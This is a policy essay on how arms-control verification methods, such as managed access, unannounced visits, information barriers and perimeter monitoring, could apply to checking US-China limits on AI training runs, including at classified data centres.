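Two states that agree to limit their weapons can both save money, yet such agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy plan an attack or win an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could end that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

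In their model, state B could secretly arm and state A wants to stop it. For a deal to work, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B prefers to comply, but A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Let τ be the chance that A detects B's effort in a given period and λ the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. G is what B gains from success, compared with what it would have if A caught and punished it. S is the most A can offer B for complying, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a small discount for the wait between periods, B complies when

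(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is B's expected loss, and the right side is B's expected gain. B forfeits the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. With invented values of 10% for λ, 1 for k, 10 for S and 60 for G, B complies if A has at least a 44% chance of detecting the attempt. If success is worth 100 to B instead of 60, that chance must be at least 89%.

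Suppose that any inspections giving A more than a 60% chance would also reveal enough for A to profit by breaking the deal. A deal is then possible in the 60-point case, at any level of openness between 44% and 60%, but impossible in the 100-point case. In general, Coe and Vaynman conclude that no deal can work when A needs more openness to be reassured than B can safely allow. The problem does not arise if A's satellites and spies are good enough without B's help. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

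How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors must look for and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The material comes from a few large, slow plants, but building a bomb takes little space and could happen at many military bases. To enforce the second ban, inspectors would have to search places full of other secrets.

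Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it still had weapons to hide. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that could reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. These cases show that governments took the trade-off seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how often it decided the outcome, since Coe and Vaynman chose three settings and each negotiation had other troubles.

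Nuclear history also shows how much exposure states will accept. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Better analysis and unwanted inference

Daley applies the argument to a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size before it starts. A joint secretariat would compare the operators' tamper-evident logs with chip inventories and ask to visit if something looked wrong.

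To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a hall has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The same facts could show how quickly the state can gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting it. According to Daley, they contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big data hall is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do both lawful and forbidden work with the same equipment.

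Better analysis may not protect a site's secrets, because software that can find a forbidden run in a stream of data can also find other information there. Daley's examples include a series of attestations that reveals how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures that reveals how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could extract from the inspectorate's stored data.

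Daley expects these worries to reinforce each other. A state that fears unwanted inferences shares less data, which leaves the other side less sure of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand more access, which revives the original fear. A stronger monitoring tool could therefore make agreement harder.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) judged that, as monitoring tools, satellites would make agreements more likely and AI would make them less likely. States keep their best algorithms secret, so an inspected state can't tell what a rival's software might learn from the data.

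Both arguments are hypothetical, and neither measures how much a real monitoring system would leak. The effect would probably be weakest if a sealed device in the inspected state did the analysis and gave inspectors only its conclusion. Both sides would have to trust the device.

### Asking narrower questions

Inspectors have already used a narrow measurement successfully under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. American inspectors could not open the missiles' launch canisters, so they measured the neutrons coming through the walls. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single one, which let the inspectors identify the missile while learning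 very little about its warheads.

Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This builds on Vaynman's idea of "demonstrable control", which requires a limit on what a tool collects and a way to prove that it collected no more. A human inspector does poorly on this test because the host can choose where she walks and confiscate her notes, but can't control where she looks or prove what she remembers. A fixed camera with a known lens does better. Vaynman notes that old equipment can be an advantage because both sides already know what it can do.

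Narrow questions can still reveal a lot if inspectors ask enough of them. Suppose inspectors choose a threshold, and a sealed device shows only whether more than that many of the example hall's 100,000 chips are training. They could start at 50,000 and halve the remaining range each time, which would give them the exact number after 17 questions (2^17 is 131,072). To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance. Even then, one answer a day for three months would show roughly when the developer starts and finishes its largest runs.

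Sometimes inspectors must check the same fact that a country wants to keep secret. Vaynman gives the example of a treaty that keeps a weapon away from military bases. To check compliance, the other side has to know where the bases are, and that also gives it a list of targets. A cap on a country's AI chips has the same problem if the country wants to hide how many it has. No instrument can remove the conflict in these cases, though negotiators may decide that the secret is worth giving up.

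Inspectors who ask a narrow question will also miss whatever the negotiators forgot to include. A device that counts training operations would not detect that a better algorithm had halved the number needed for a dangerous model. In the earlier invented example, better instruments might raise the safe level of detection from 60% to 90%, which would be barely enough to make the 100-point deal possible. Narrower measurement therefore makes more agreements possible, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

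### Managed access

Managed access means letting inspectors in under restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the check. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reserves challenge inspections for specially designated inspectors and sets out how the inspected state may limit what they see. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, and let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter rather than all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual members of the team to part of the site.

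In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might, for instance, lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex also requires inspectors to consider proposals the state makes, at any stage of the visit, for protecting unrelated secrets.

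The IAEA's additional protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, and to meet safety or security rules. The state normally declares in advance which places need restrictions and why. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, stress that the restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. If an operator hides too much, the agency typically returns once the two sides have clarified the limits.

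Agreeing on the restrictions beforehand avoids disputes when inspectors arrive. When the United States prepared its protocol with the IAEA, it attached an arrangement describing some, but not all, of the protective measures it meant to use, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

All these tools have rough equivalents in a data hall.

| Tool | Possible use in a data hall | Where the comparison fails |
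|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment | Panels hide the cooling system and experimental servers | A panel can also hide undeclared chips |
| Switching off displays | Staff lock screens that show customers' data or code | The records behind the screens may be the only evidence of a violation |
| Random choice of rooms | Inspectors pick some of the rooms | Operators can move computing work to another room without moving any equipment |
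| Limits on instruments | Devices read only hashes and agreed log entries | There is no list of forbidden computations like the list of forbidden chemicals |
| Duty to offer other evidence | The operator supplies power records or lets inspectors re-run a sample of the work | The operator may have created the substitute evidence itself |

Choosing rooms at random looks especially useful against a large training run. Suppose the example hall has 50 rooms with 2,000 chips each. Finishing the forbidden run within 90 days takes about 26,000 chips, or 13 full rooms. If inspectors picked ten rooms at random, they would have a 97% chance of entering at least one of the 13, and the operator could keep the other 40 rooms closed. This works only if the operator cannot move the work after learning which rooms they picked, and if inspectors can recognise the forbidden work.

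Covering equipment works less well in a data hall than in a chemical plant. Inspectors can still recognise a covered reactor by its size and pipes, but eight AI chips fit inside one ordinary server. Inspectors could ask the operator to weigh a covered rack or show its power use, which would rule out a rack full of busy chips but not a few idle ones.

Builders can prevent some of these conflicts. Durst and colleagues advise designers to lay out an enrichment plant so that inspectors who arrive at short notice do not see sensitive technology. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. An operator could put confidential chip experiments in a separate building, so that inspectors counting ordinary chips would not walk past them.

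### Surprise visits to enrichment plants

The IAEA has for decades made unannounced inspections of uranium enrichment plants while protecting the plants' secrets. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power stations usually contains up to about 5%, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Most modern plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Pipes carry the gas from one centrifuge to the next in a linked group called a cascade. An operator who reconnected the pipes could use the same centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

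Inspectors therefore need to enter the cascade hall. But the design of a good centrifuge is commercially valuable, and it could help another country build a secret plant. In the early 1980s, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together countries with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates to work on this problem. A US paper for the project compared approaches that gave inspectors different degrees of access to the cascades at a planned plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. The project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access".

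Under this arrangement, the IAEA typically asks to enter the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Durst and colleagues report four to 14 such visits a year, at times the country can't predict, though some countries don't allow them at night, at weekends or on holidays. The low number of visits helps protect the plant's secrets, and the two hours give staff time to put sensitive items away.

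Inspectors follow a route agreed in advance. The plant's layout has to let them walk the hall from end to end and trace the pipes, so builders may colour-code the pipes and run them overhead or under removable floor panels. The inspectors look for undeclared equipment that could feed gas in or take it out, and for cascades joined in a new way. They compare what they see with an album of reference photographs, which contains sensitive details and therefore stays at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

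Inspectors can also hold a radiation detector against the main pipes to check whether the gas inside is highly enriched, and wipe surfaces to collect particles for a laboratory. The IAEA's criteria allow them to sample the gas in the cascade hall, but operators rarely permit this, so inspectors normally sample it elsewhere. Operators generally don't allow IAEA video cameras in the hall either.

The centrifuges stay closed, and their housings normally hide the rotors, bearings, magnetic drives and the scoops that draw off the gas, none of which inspectors need to see. Operators may also cover instrument displays that would reveal how the machines run. Some newer inspection tools collect more information than inspectors need. For example, a laser scanner that maps a plant's equipment can record intricate design details, so the two sides have to control who stores its images.

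The IAEA's goal is to detect 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month. If surprise visits to the cascades came on random dates, the chance of at least one in any given 30-day period would be 28% with four visits a year and 68% with 14. The agency's system also includes monthly scheduled inspections or several random ones a year, and measurements of the uranium going in and out.

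Inspections of data halls could follow much of this procedure. Inspectors would reach the hall within two hours and walk an agreed route past the racks, which could stay covered, as centrifuges do. They could compare the cables with jointly sealed photographs and look for new high-speed links between groups of chips that the agreement requires to be separate, much as IAEA inspectors look for new pipes between cascades.

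Centrifuge plant inspections are a poor model for data centres because rerouting gas takes physical work, while an operator can redirect data through existing cables with a few commands. The two hours' notice would also give the operator time to restore approved firmware, and computing leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. The hardest problem is that evidence of a forbidden run travels through the same cables as the developer's trade secrets, whereas a centrifuge's main secrets are inside its housing and evidence of cheating is in the pipes outside.

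### Information barriers

Inspectors face a similar difficulty when verifying that nuclear warheads have been dismantled. A state might agree to destroy 100 warheads and then send 100 empty casings to be cut up. Inspectors could detect the swap with a radiation detector, but its full readings would help reveal the warhead's design, which non-nuclear states must not learn because it could help them build a bomb.

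An information barrier solves this by hiding the readings from the inspector. A sealed box contains a detector and a simple computer. The detector records the energies of gamma rays from the warhead, and the computer uses them to work out, for example, whether the warhead contains weapons-grade plutonium. The box shows only the result, as a green or red light. It has shielding, no outside connection and no permanent memory for the readings, and it cuts its own power if anyone opens it.

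Some enrichment plants use a simple method based on a similar idea. A monitor fixed to the pipes can give a "go/no go" result that shows whether highly enriched uranium is present.

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, tried to make such measurements acceptable to the United States, Russia and the IAEA. The IAEA would have monitored plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its secret shape or exact composition. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials an information barrier working on a component from a real weapon. The officials saw only lights showing whether the component passed each test.

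A Russian laboratory at Sarov built another system with American help and demonstrated it in 2009. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material, and whether there was more than two kilograms of plutonium. Any mass above two kilograms gives the same light, so the exact mass stays hidden.

The technical work went well, but the two countries never put the system into use, and the initiative ended without an agreement in force. A green light did not prove that the box contained a warhead, because two kilograms of weapons plutonium in any shape would pass the tests.

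### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that such weapons had been dismantled. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they reversed their real positions. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the non-nuclear state sending inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the teams could practise without revealing any real weapon design.

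The British inspectors followed the mock bomb through the facility using seals, cameras and managed access. Britain and Norway had jointly designed an information barrier that recognised the gamma rays from cobalt, and it worked. They held another exercise in Britain in 2010, with Norwegians as the inspectors, and later built a version of the barrier for plutonium.

These exercises showed that the two sides could agree on the procedures and build the instrument together. But Britain and Norway are allies and neither had a strong reason to cheat, so the exercises could not show how well the procedures would work against a state willing to spend years defeating them.

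### Comparing warheads without learning about them

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a more ambitious test that applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. Inspectors first obtain a warhead they have reason to believe is real, perhaps by choosing it at random from a deployed missile. They then check whether another object matches it.

A beam of neutrons passes through the object and into a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern would normally form a picture of the warhead. To hide it, the host secretly loads each detector before the test with counts that are the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead produces.

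Suppose a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through at one spot, and every detector should finish at 1,000. The host loads the detector at that spot with 600 beforehand. After a genuine warhead is tested, the detector shows 1,000, give or take a random scatter of about 32. Every other detector shows about the same total, so the inspectors see a uniform field with no image of the warhead. If a fake lets 550 neutrons through at that spot, the total is 1,150. The fake stands out because the excess is nearly five times the usual scatter.

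The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host is required to supply two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which goes behind the known warhead and which behind the other object. A set tailored to the fake would end up behind the genuine warhead half the time, exposing the cheating. After ten rounds, the chance of the cheating going undetected would be 1 in 1,024.

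In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, using gel detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles. The equipment distinguished matching arrangements from altered ones. In 2018 physicists at MIT tested a related method on mock warheads. Their version scrambles the result by passing the radiation through a foil whose composition only the host knows.

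The zero-knowledge guarantee holds only for a perfect match. If the host misaligned a genuine warhead, the detectors would record the differences, which could reveal part of its design. The check also depends on the inspectors having chosen a genuine warhead as the reference.

### Who trusts the measuring device

Both the host and the inspectors have to trust an information barrier. The host won't let a device supplied by the inspectors near a warhead, because it might contain a hidden recorder, and the inspectors won't trust one supplied by the host, because it might be rigged to show a green light whatever it measures. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host may never let it leave, because it could contain traces of secret data. The inspectors may therefore be unable to examine it afterwards.

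Random selection partly solves this. Suppose the two sides make ten identical boxes and the inspectors choose one to use and five to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged one box, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of using it and a 50% chance of finding it among the five. Rigging more boxes would lower the host's chance of getting one used without any being found. But these figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged box. If a manufacturer had hidden a fault in a chip used in all ten, dismantling them might reveal nothing.

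The bubble detectors avoid much of this problem because they have no electronics. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser instead built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Its makers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough for experts to examine under a microscope. No two rival nuclear powers have yet agreed to rely on either kind of device for a treaty.

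An AI version might be a sealed box that reads a hall's detailed records, adds up the training operations and shows a green light if the total is under the cap. Inspectors would not see which models the developer had trained or how. A 1970s processor could do the addition and even compute a few hashes, but it could not repeat a sample of the work to check that the records were true. Repeating the work takes modern AI chips, which are far harder to examine. Cankaya and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using network taps that don't rely on a processor trusted by both sides, though someone still has to analyse what the taps record.

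A warhead barrier also has the advantage of measuring gamma rays, which plutonium emits whether or not the host cooperates. Better hardware can't give the AI box this advantage, because the box reads records that the operator's own machines produce.

Inspectors can check that two copies of a model match by comparing hashes, which is much simpler than comparing warheads with a neutron beam. But a state builds many warheads to the same design, whereas each training run is different, so inspectors have no standard forbidden run to compare it with. They would need a proof that the run obeyed a general rule, which is harder. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which concerns checks on AI outputs such as medical assessments, points to known limits on how quickly anyone can verify certain computations that consult outside information, even when privacy is not a concern.

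Rivals could start building and attacking such devices together before they negotiate a treaty. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, proposes an exchange of verification experts and warns against planning only for the worst case. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to monitor nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing in which engineers measure what a device detects and what it leaks. Each country could run the first rounds separately, so neither side would have to let the other into a working data hall.

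## Inspecting classified AI data centres

Managed access works when the host can cover a few sensitive things and show inspectors the rest, but in a classified data centre the host may want to cover everything. A state could keep such sites out of an agreement, but its rivals would wonder what it was computing there and would probably demand the same exemption for their own classified sites.

### What a classified site hides

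A list of a site's users shows which agencies work together. Its workloads may show which weapon a laboratory is simulating or whom an intelligence service is watching. A rival with a copy of the model weights could run the model, search it for weaknesses and perhaps recover some of its secret training data. An attacker could use the network layout to plan a hack and the location to plan a missile strike. Sometimes even the site's existence is secret, because a large computer beside a listening station suggests how much the station collects.

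Inspectors don't need most of this. They can count chips without knowing who uses them. Location is harder to protect. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, each state would give a technical body the location, serial numbers and connections of all its AI chips in clusters above the 16-chip limit, and update the list at least every 90 days. The technical body would pass all of this information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A state that listed a secret hall would therefore reveal its location to its main rival.

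Governments have already moved frontier models onto classified systems. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would install an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer, which would move to a classified network and serve researchers at three weapons laboratories. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that US national-security agencies were using versions of Claude built for classified work. The following month the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the department's classified network.

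These announcements mainly concern the use of finished models. They don't show how much training takes place on classified systems, and China publishes far less about its own. But since the same chips can usually both train and run models, a promise that a secret hall only runs finished models would need checking as much as any other.

### Two American exclusions

The United States has already kept secret sites out of nuclear inspections. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept IAEA inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept them anyway, except at sites important to national security. Countries such as Germany and Japan had feared that inspections would raise their companies' costs and expose trade secrets while American competitors avoided inspection.

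The United States repeated the offer when it signed its additional protocol in 1998. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that Washington alone decides when to use the national-security exclusion, which can cover activities even at civil nuclear sites. Washington may also use managed access to protect national-security secrets, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have. The implementing law in the U.S. Code rules out both declarations and visits for excluded activities, so the IAEA does not even receive a description of them.

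This exclusion did the agreement little harm. The United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons, and its protocol contains no disarmament promises, so it could not have used the excluded sites to hide a breach of one. Inspections in the United States served mainly to share the burden and to help the IAEA develop its methods.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, binds the United States like every other member. Yet the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of trying to weaken verification rules that the United States had spent two decades negotiating.

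Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the president's power to refuse inspections as the most damaging of three American exemptions. The other two stopped chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis and sharply limited the number of plants open to routine inspection. India and Russia had taken steps towards copying the exemptions. Tucker warned that a country such as Iran might also claim the power to refuse inspections, and that the United States could hardly object, even if no president had ever used it. He suggested that the president pledge not to use the power, so that the United States could request inspections in other countries without inviting them to refuse in the same way.

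An AI agreement between the United States and China would resemble the chemical case because the same limits would bind both sides. If each could exclude any site it chose, each would have to assume the worst about the other's excluded sites. An American official who wanted to exclude Los Alamos would have to accept the same exclusion for a Chinese military laboratory with ten times as many chips. Both governments would therefore have a reason to limit the exclusion, or to offer some evidence from the sites it covers.

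### Five ways to handle a secret site

| Approach | What it could prove | What it reveals | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the site but cap its chips | The site is too small to finish a forbidden run quickly | Roughly how many chips it has | The state smuggles in chips, or a better algorithm needs fewer |
| Watch the perimeter and gates | How much equipment and electricity go in | Location, deliveries and busy periods | Staff carry in small items, or the site has a hidden generator |
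| Replace entry with automated checks | The monitored chips stayed within the limits | A short signed statement | Some chips have no monitor, or the host has defeated it |
| Admit specially approved inspectors | Chips, seals and firmware match the declaration | Whatever the inspectors see and remember | The host approves only people likely to miss a violation |
| Erase the secrets, restart, inspect and restore (illustration) | What hardware the hall contains | Capacity and parts of the layout | The erasure also removes evidence of earlier work |

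A state could combine several of these, and probably would have to.

### Excluding a site but capping its chips

*Part III* of the flexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that states could cap a country's total data-centre compute by tracking chips through the supply chain, without special hardware in the chips. They could cap compute at secret sites the same way. Manufacturers would report which chips they delivered to each government, and those chips would count against that government's allowance for secret sites until inspectors saw them destroyed or moved to a declared hall.

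The allowance would have to apply to all of a state's secret sites combined. A single site with 1,000 chips would need more than six years for the example run, but a state that could efficiently link 20 such sites would finish it in about 116 days.

The safe size of the allowance also depends on the training cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the example, and 1,000 chips could reach that in 23 days. Under a limit that low, almost any useful military data centre could break the agreement. Exclusion is much easier to accept if the agreement bans only the very largest runs.

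The cap also weakens as technology improves. If a better algorithm let developers train the same model with a quarter of the computation, 1,000 chips could do the work that once took 4,000. Negotiators would have to revise the cap regularly, and each revision would reopen the argument over how much secret computing each side deserved.

### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 INF Treaty offers the best precedent for monitoring a secret site from outside. It let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20 missiles. Votkinsk had previously been closed to foreigners, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Soviet inspectors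 went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, as later under START, resident inspectors checked vehicles leaving the plants that were large enough to carry a missile. They could weigh these vehicles and scan some of them, but Scher and colleagues point out that the inspectors could not enter the plants. The US president said in the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, published by FAS, that the treaty's short-notice inspections would protect forces outside the treaty and other sensitive intelligence and defence facilities.

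Soviet officials objected even to an instrument outside the factory, the American-installed CargoScan, which imaged the contents of railcars. Before it could operate, the two sides agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that kept it within the terms they had already negotiated. The machine was working by the end of March 1990, according to FAS, and the arrangement then ran largely as the negotiators had planned. Inspectors at a data centre should expect similar arguments over every meter they install at the perimeter, and a treaty could save time by specifying the settings in advance.

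AI chips are far easier to carry past a gate than missiles, but a forbidden run needs many of them. Finishing the example run in 90 days takes about 26,000 chips. If 200 employees each carried in one chip a day, they would need 130 days, and they would still have to bring in servers, power supplies and cooling. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers would weigh more than 400 tonnes in total. Inspectors at the gate could miss a few dozen chips but should notice a delivery of that size.

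Inspectors could also measure a site's electricity use. At one kilowatt per chip, the example run uses about 56 million kilowatt-hours, however many chips share the work. A site that drew 1.3 megawatts would need five years to use that much, even if all its power went to the run. Inspectors could therefore use a sealed meter on the supply cable to enforce a rough compute limit without anyone entering the building. The electricity limit would have to fall as chips became more efficient, and inspectors would have to watch fuel deliveries in case the site had its own generators.

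The power readings could reveal secrets. If an intelligence agency's computers became twice as busy one night, a rival might guess that an operation was about to begin. To prevent this, the meter could report only a quarterly total, or only whether the total had passed the limit. A state that thought even these reports revealed too much could run its machines at a constant load, though this would use more electricity.

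Scher and colleagues doubt that perimeter evidence alone would give reasonable assurance, because power, heat and network traffic provide only clues about the work inside. They seem right when inspectors need to know what a large hall is computing, but the same clues may be enough to judge whether a small hall could have finished a huge training run.

A large gate-monitoring programme would also be expensive. Thirty resident inspectors at each of 20 secret sites would be 600 people on each side, not counting their escorts. The INF Treaty allowed resident inspectors at only one plant in each country.

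### Replacing entry with automated checks

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body set different procedures for different data centres, depending on how sensitive each site is and how likely it is to be used for AI. More sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for any inspectors who enter. They have in mind military and intelligence computers that are large enough to fall under the agreement but may have nothing to do with AI. They acknowledge that some states might see different treatment as unfair. A country with no large military data centres would gain nothing from the lighter rules.

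Aarne and Petrie describe a very restrictive version in which a government or military data centre would have no connection to outside networks and would release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance. They think checks on such sites could matter even more than checks on companies.

Engineers from both sides could fit a flexHEG processor to every chip before the host brought any secrets into the hall. Each processor would count its chip's training operations. A central device would add the counts, compare the total with the cap and sign a statement each quarter confirming only that the hall had stayed below it. Host officials would read the statement, copy it to a blank disk and hand the disk to the other side, which would check the signature.

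Even a message this short could leak secrets. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same statement can have an enormous number of valid signatures. A device with a hidden flaw could encode information in which signature it produces, and 256 bits would be enough to leak an encryption key. The host could prevent this by requiring a method that produces only one valid signature for each statement.

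The host has reason to worry about hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and have the device lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each processor would expose a false result from the other, though both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compared the outputs.

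Automated checks could also verify narrower claims. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biological laboratory that wants to show it is analysing dangerous data without using it to train a powerful model. The laboratory could keep the analysis secret, but it would need other safeguards to show that nobody was taking the data elsewhere for training.

International inspectorates already rely heavily on instruments. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors employed by international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom one state sends to another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring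 the main check on AI and use site visits to investigate anomalies.

If a monitor at a secret site fails or raises an alarm, the host may not allow a visit, and the other side can't easily tell whether a sensor is broken or a forbidden run is under way. Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch chips off when the available methods cannot give enough assurance, and let inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off. A company might lose revenue as a result, but a military command might lose an important system because of a faulty sensor, so a second, independent monitor would be worth its cost.

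### Admitting a few approved people

A state might find a small team of foreigners easier to accept than a foreign device, because it can choose the people. Under the INF Treaty, each side had to hand over lists of proposed inspectors and aircrew within a day of the treaty taking effect, according to FAS. Under the U.S. Code, the president can reject an individual chemical inspector who would pose a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and no court may review the decision.

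The main difficulty in inspecting classified AI data centres is finding inspectors whom both sides would accept. Each government would distrust an inspector tied to the other, such as an engineer with an American security clearance or one from the Chinese military. They might agree on two engineers from a neutral country who could enter only together. Those engineers would also need to know enough about AI chips to recognise tampering. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn in frontier AI development. An inspectorate that paid ordinary salaries might recruit people who were able to count servers but lacked the expertise to detect modifications.

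Approved inspectors seem most useful for brief, physical tasks, such as replacing a failed monitor or checking seals, which they could do with the screens off and the racks covered. They would be a poor choice for reviewing logs, because the host could not make them forget what they had read.

### An illustration: erase, inspect and restore

The procedure below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or published proposal. The host would temporarily remove the secrets from a hall, let inspectors examine the machines in an agreed blank condition, and then put everything back.

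The host first sends the other side a hash of the hall's complete logs, then copies its data to encrypted drives. Both sides seal the drives in a vault inside the site. The host clears the chips' memory, removes any remaining storage and restarts the machines with approved firmware. Inspectors enter, count the chips, request attestations and open a random sample of servers. They run a known calculation to see whether the hall has the capacity the host declared. After they leave, the host searches the hall for hidden devices, opens the vault and restores its work.

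Copying ten petabytes at 100 gigabytes a second takes about 28 hours, and restoring the data takes just as long. With one day for the visit and another for the search, the hall would be out of service for a little over four days. Two visits a year would take up about 2% of its working time. A military user could divide the hall into quarters and open them to inspectors one at a time, though it would then have to prove that it had not moved chips between quarters.

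Inspectors would learn a good deal about the hardware from this procedure, but almost nothing about what it had been doing. Clearing the memory destroys evidence, so a cheating host would do it willingly. The hash of the logs would stop the host from rewriting them later only if someone could eventually check them. The host could also reinstall forbidden software an hour after the inspectors left. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the procedure with monitors that stayed in the hall, and it might be most useful for proving that nobody had tampered with the monitors.

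### How hosts prepare

A host can do much to prepare a site before inspectors arrive. In the early 1990s, for example, the US Defense Department set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to help military bases and contractors protect secrets during arms-control inspections. Its specialists studied what inspectors could learn from each site, advised staff on covering or moving sensitive items and choosing inspectors' routes, and trained escorts. They aimed to let each site meet its treaty duties without revealing anything else.

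U.S. law on IAEA inspections requires escorts and also requires the president to have experts assess, at least every five years, whether national-security information remains protected, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*. Citizens of states that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism may not enter the country to carry out these inspections.

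A data-centre operator could do most of the preparation before any inspection request arrived. It could list what each room would reveal, fit permanent covers to secret equipment, keep classified cables in closed channels, and choose a route that passed the chips but not the users' desks. Staff could rehearse the route with colleagues playing the inspectors. A site with a standing plan might admit a real team within two hours, while one that started planning on the day might need two days, even if it was acting in good faith.

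The same preparation could help a host hide violations, so inspectors would need a record of everything the host moved, covered or switched off after receiving notice. Cameras could make this record, and the two sides could keep it under joint seal and open it only if a dispute arose.

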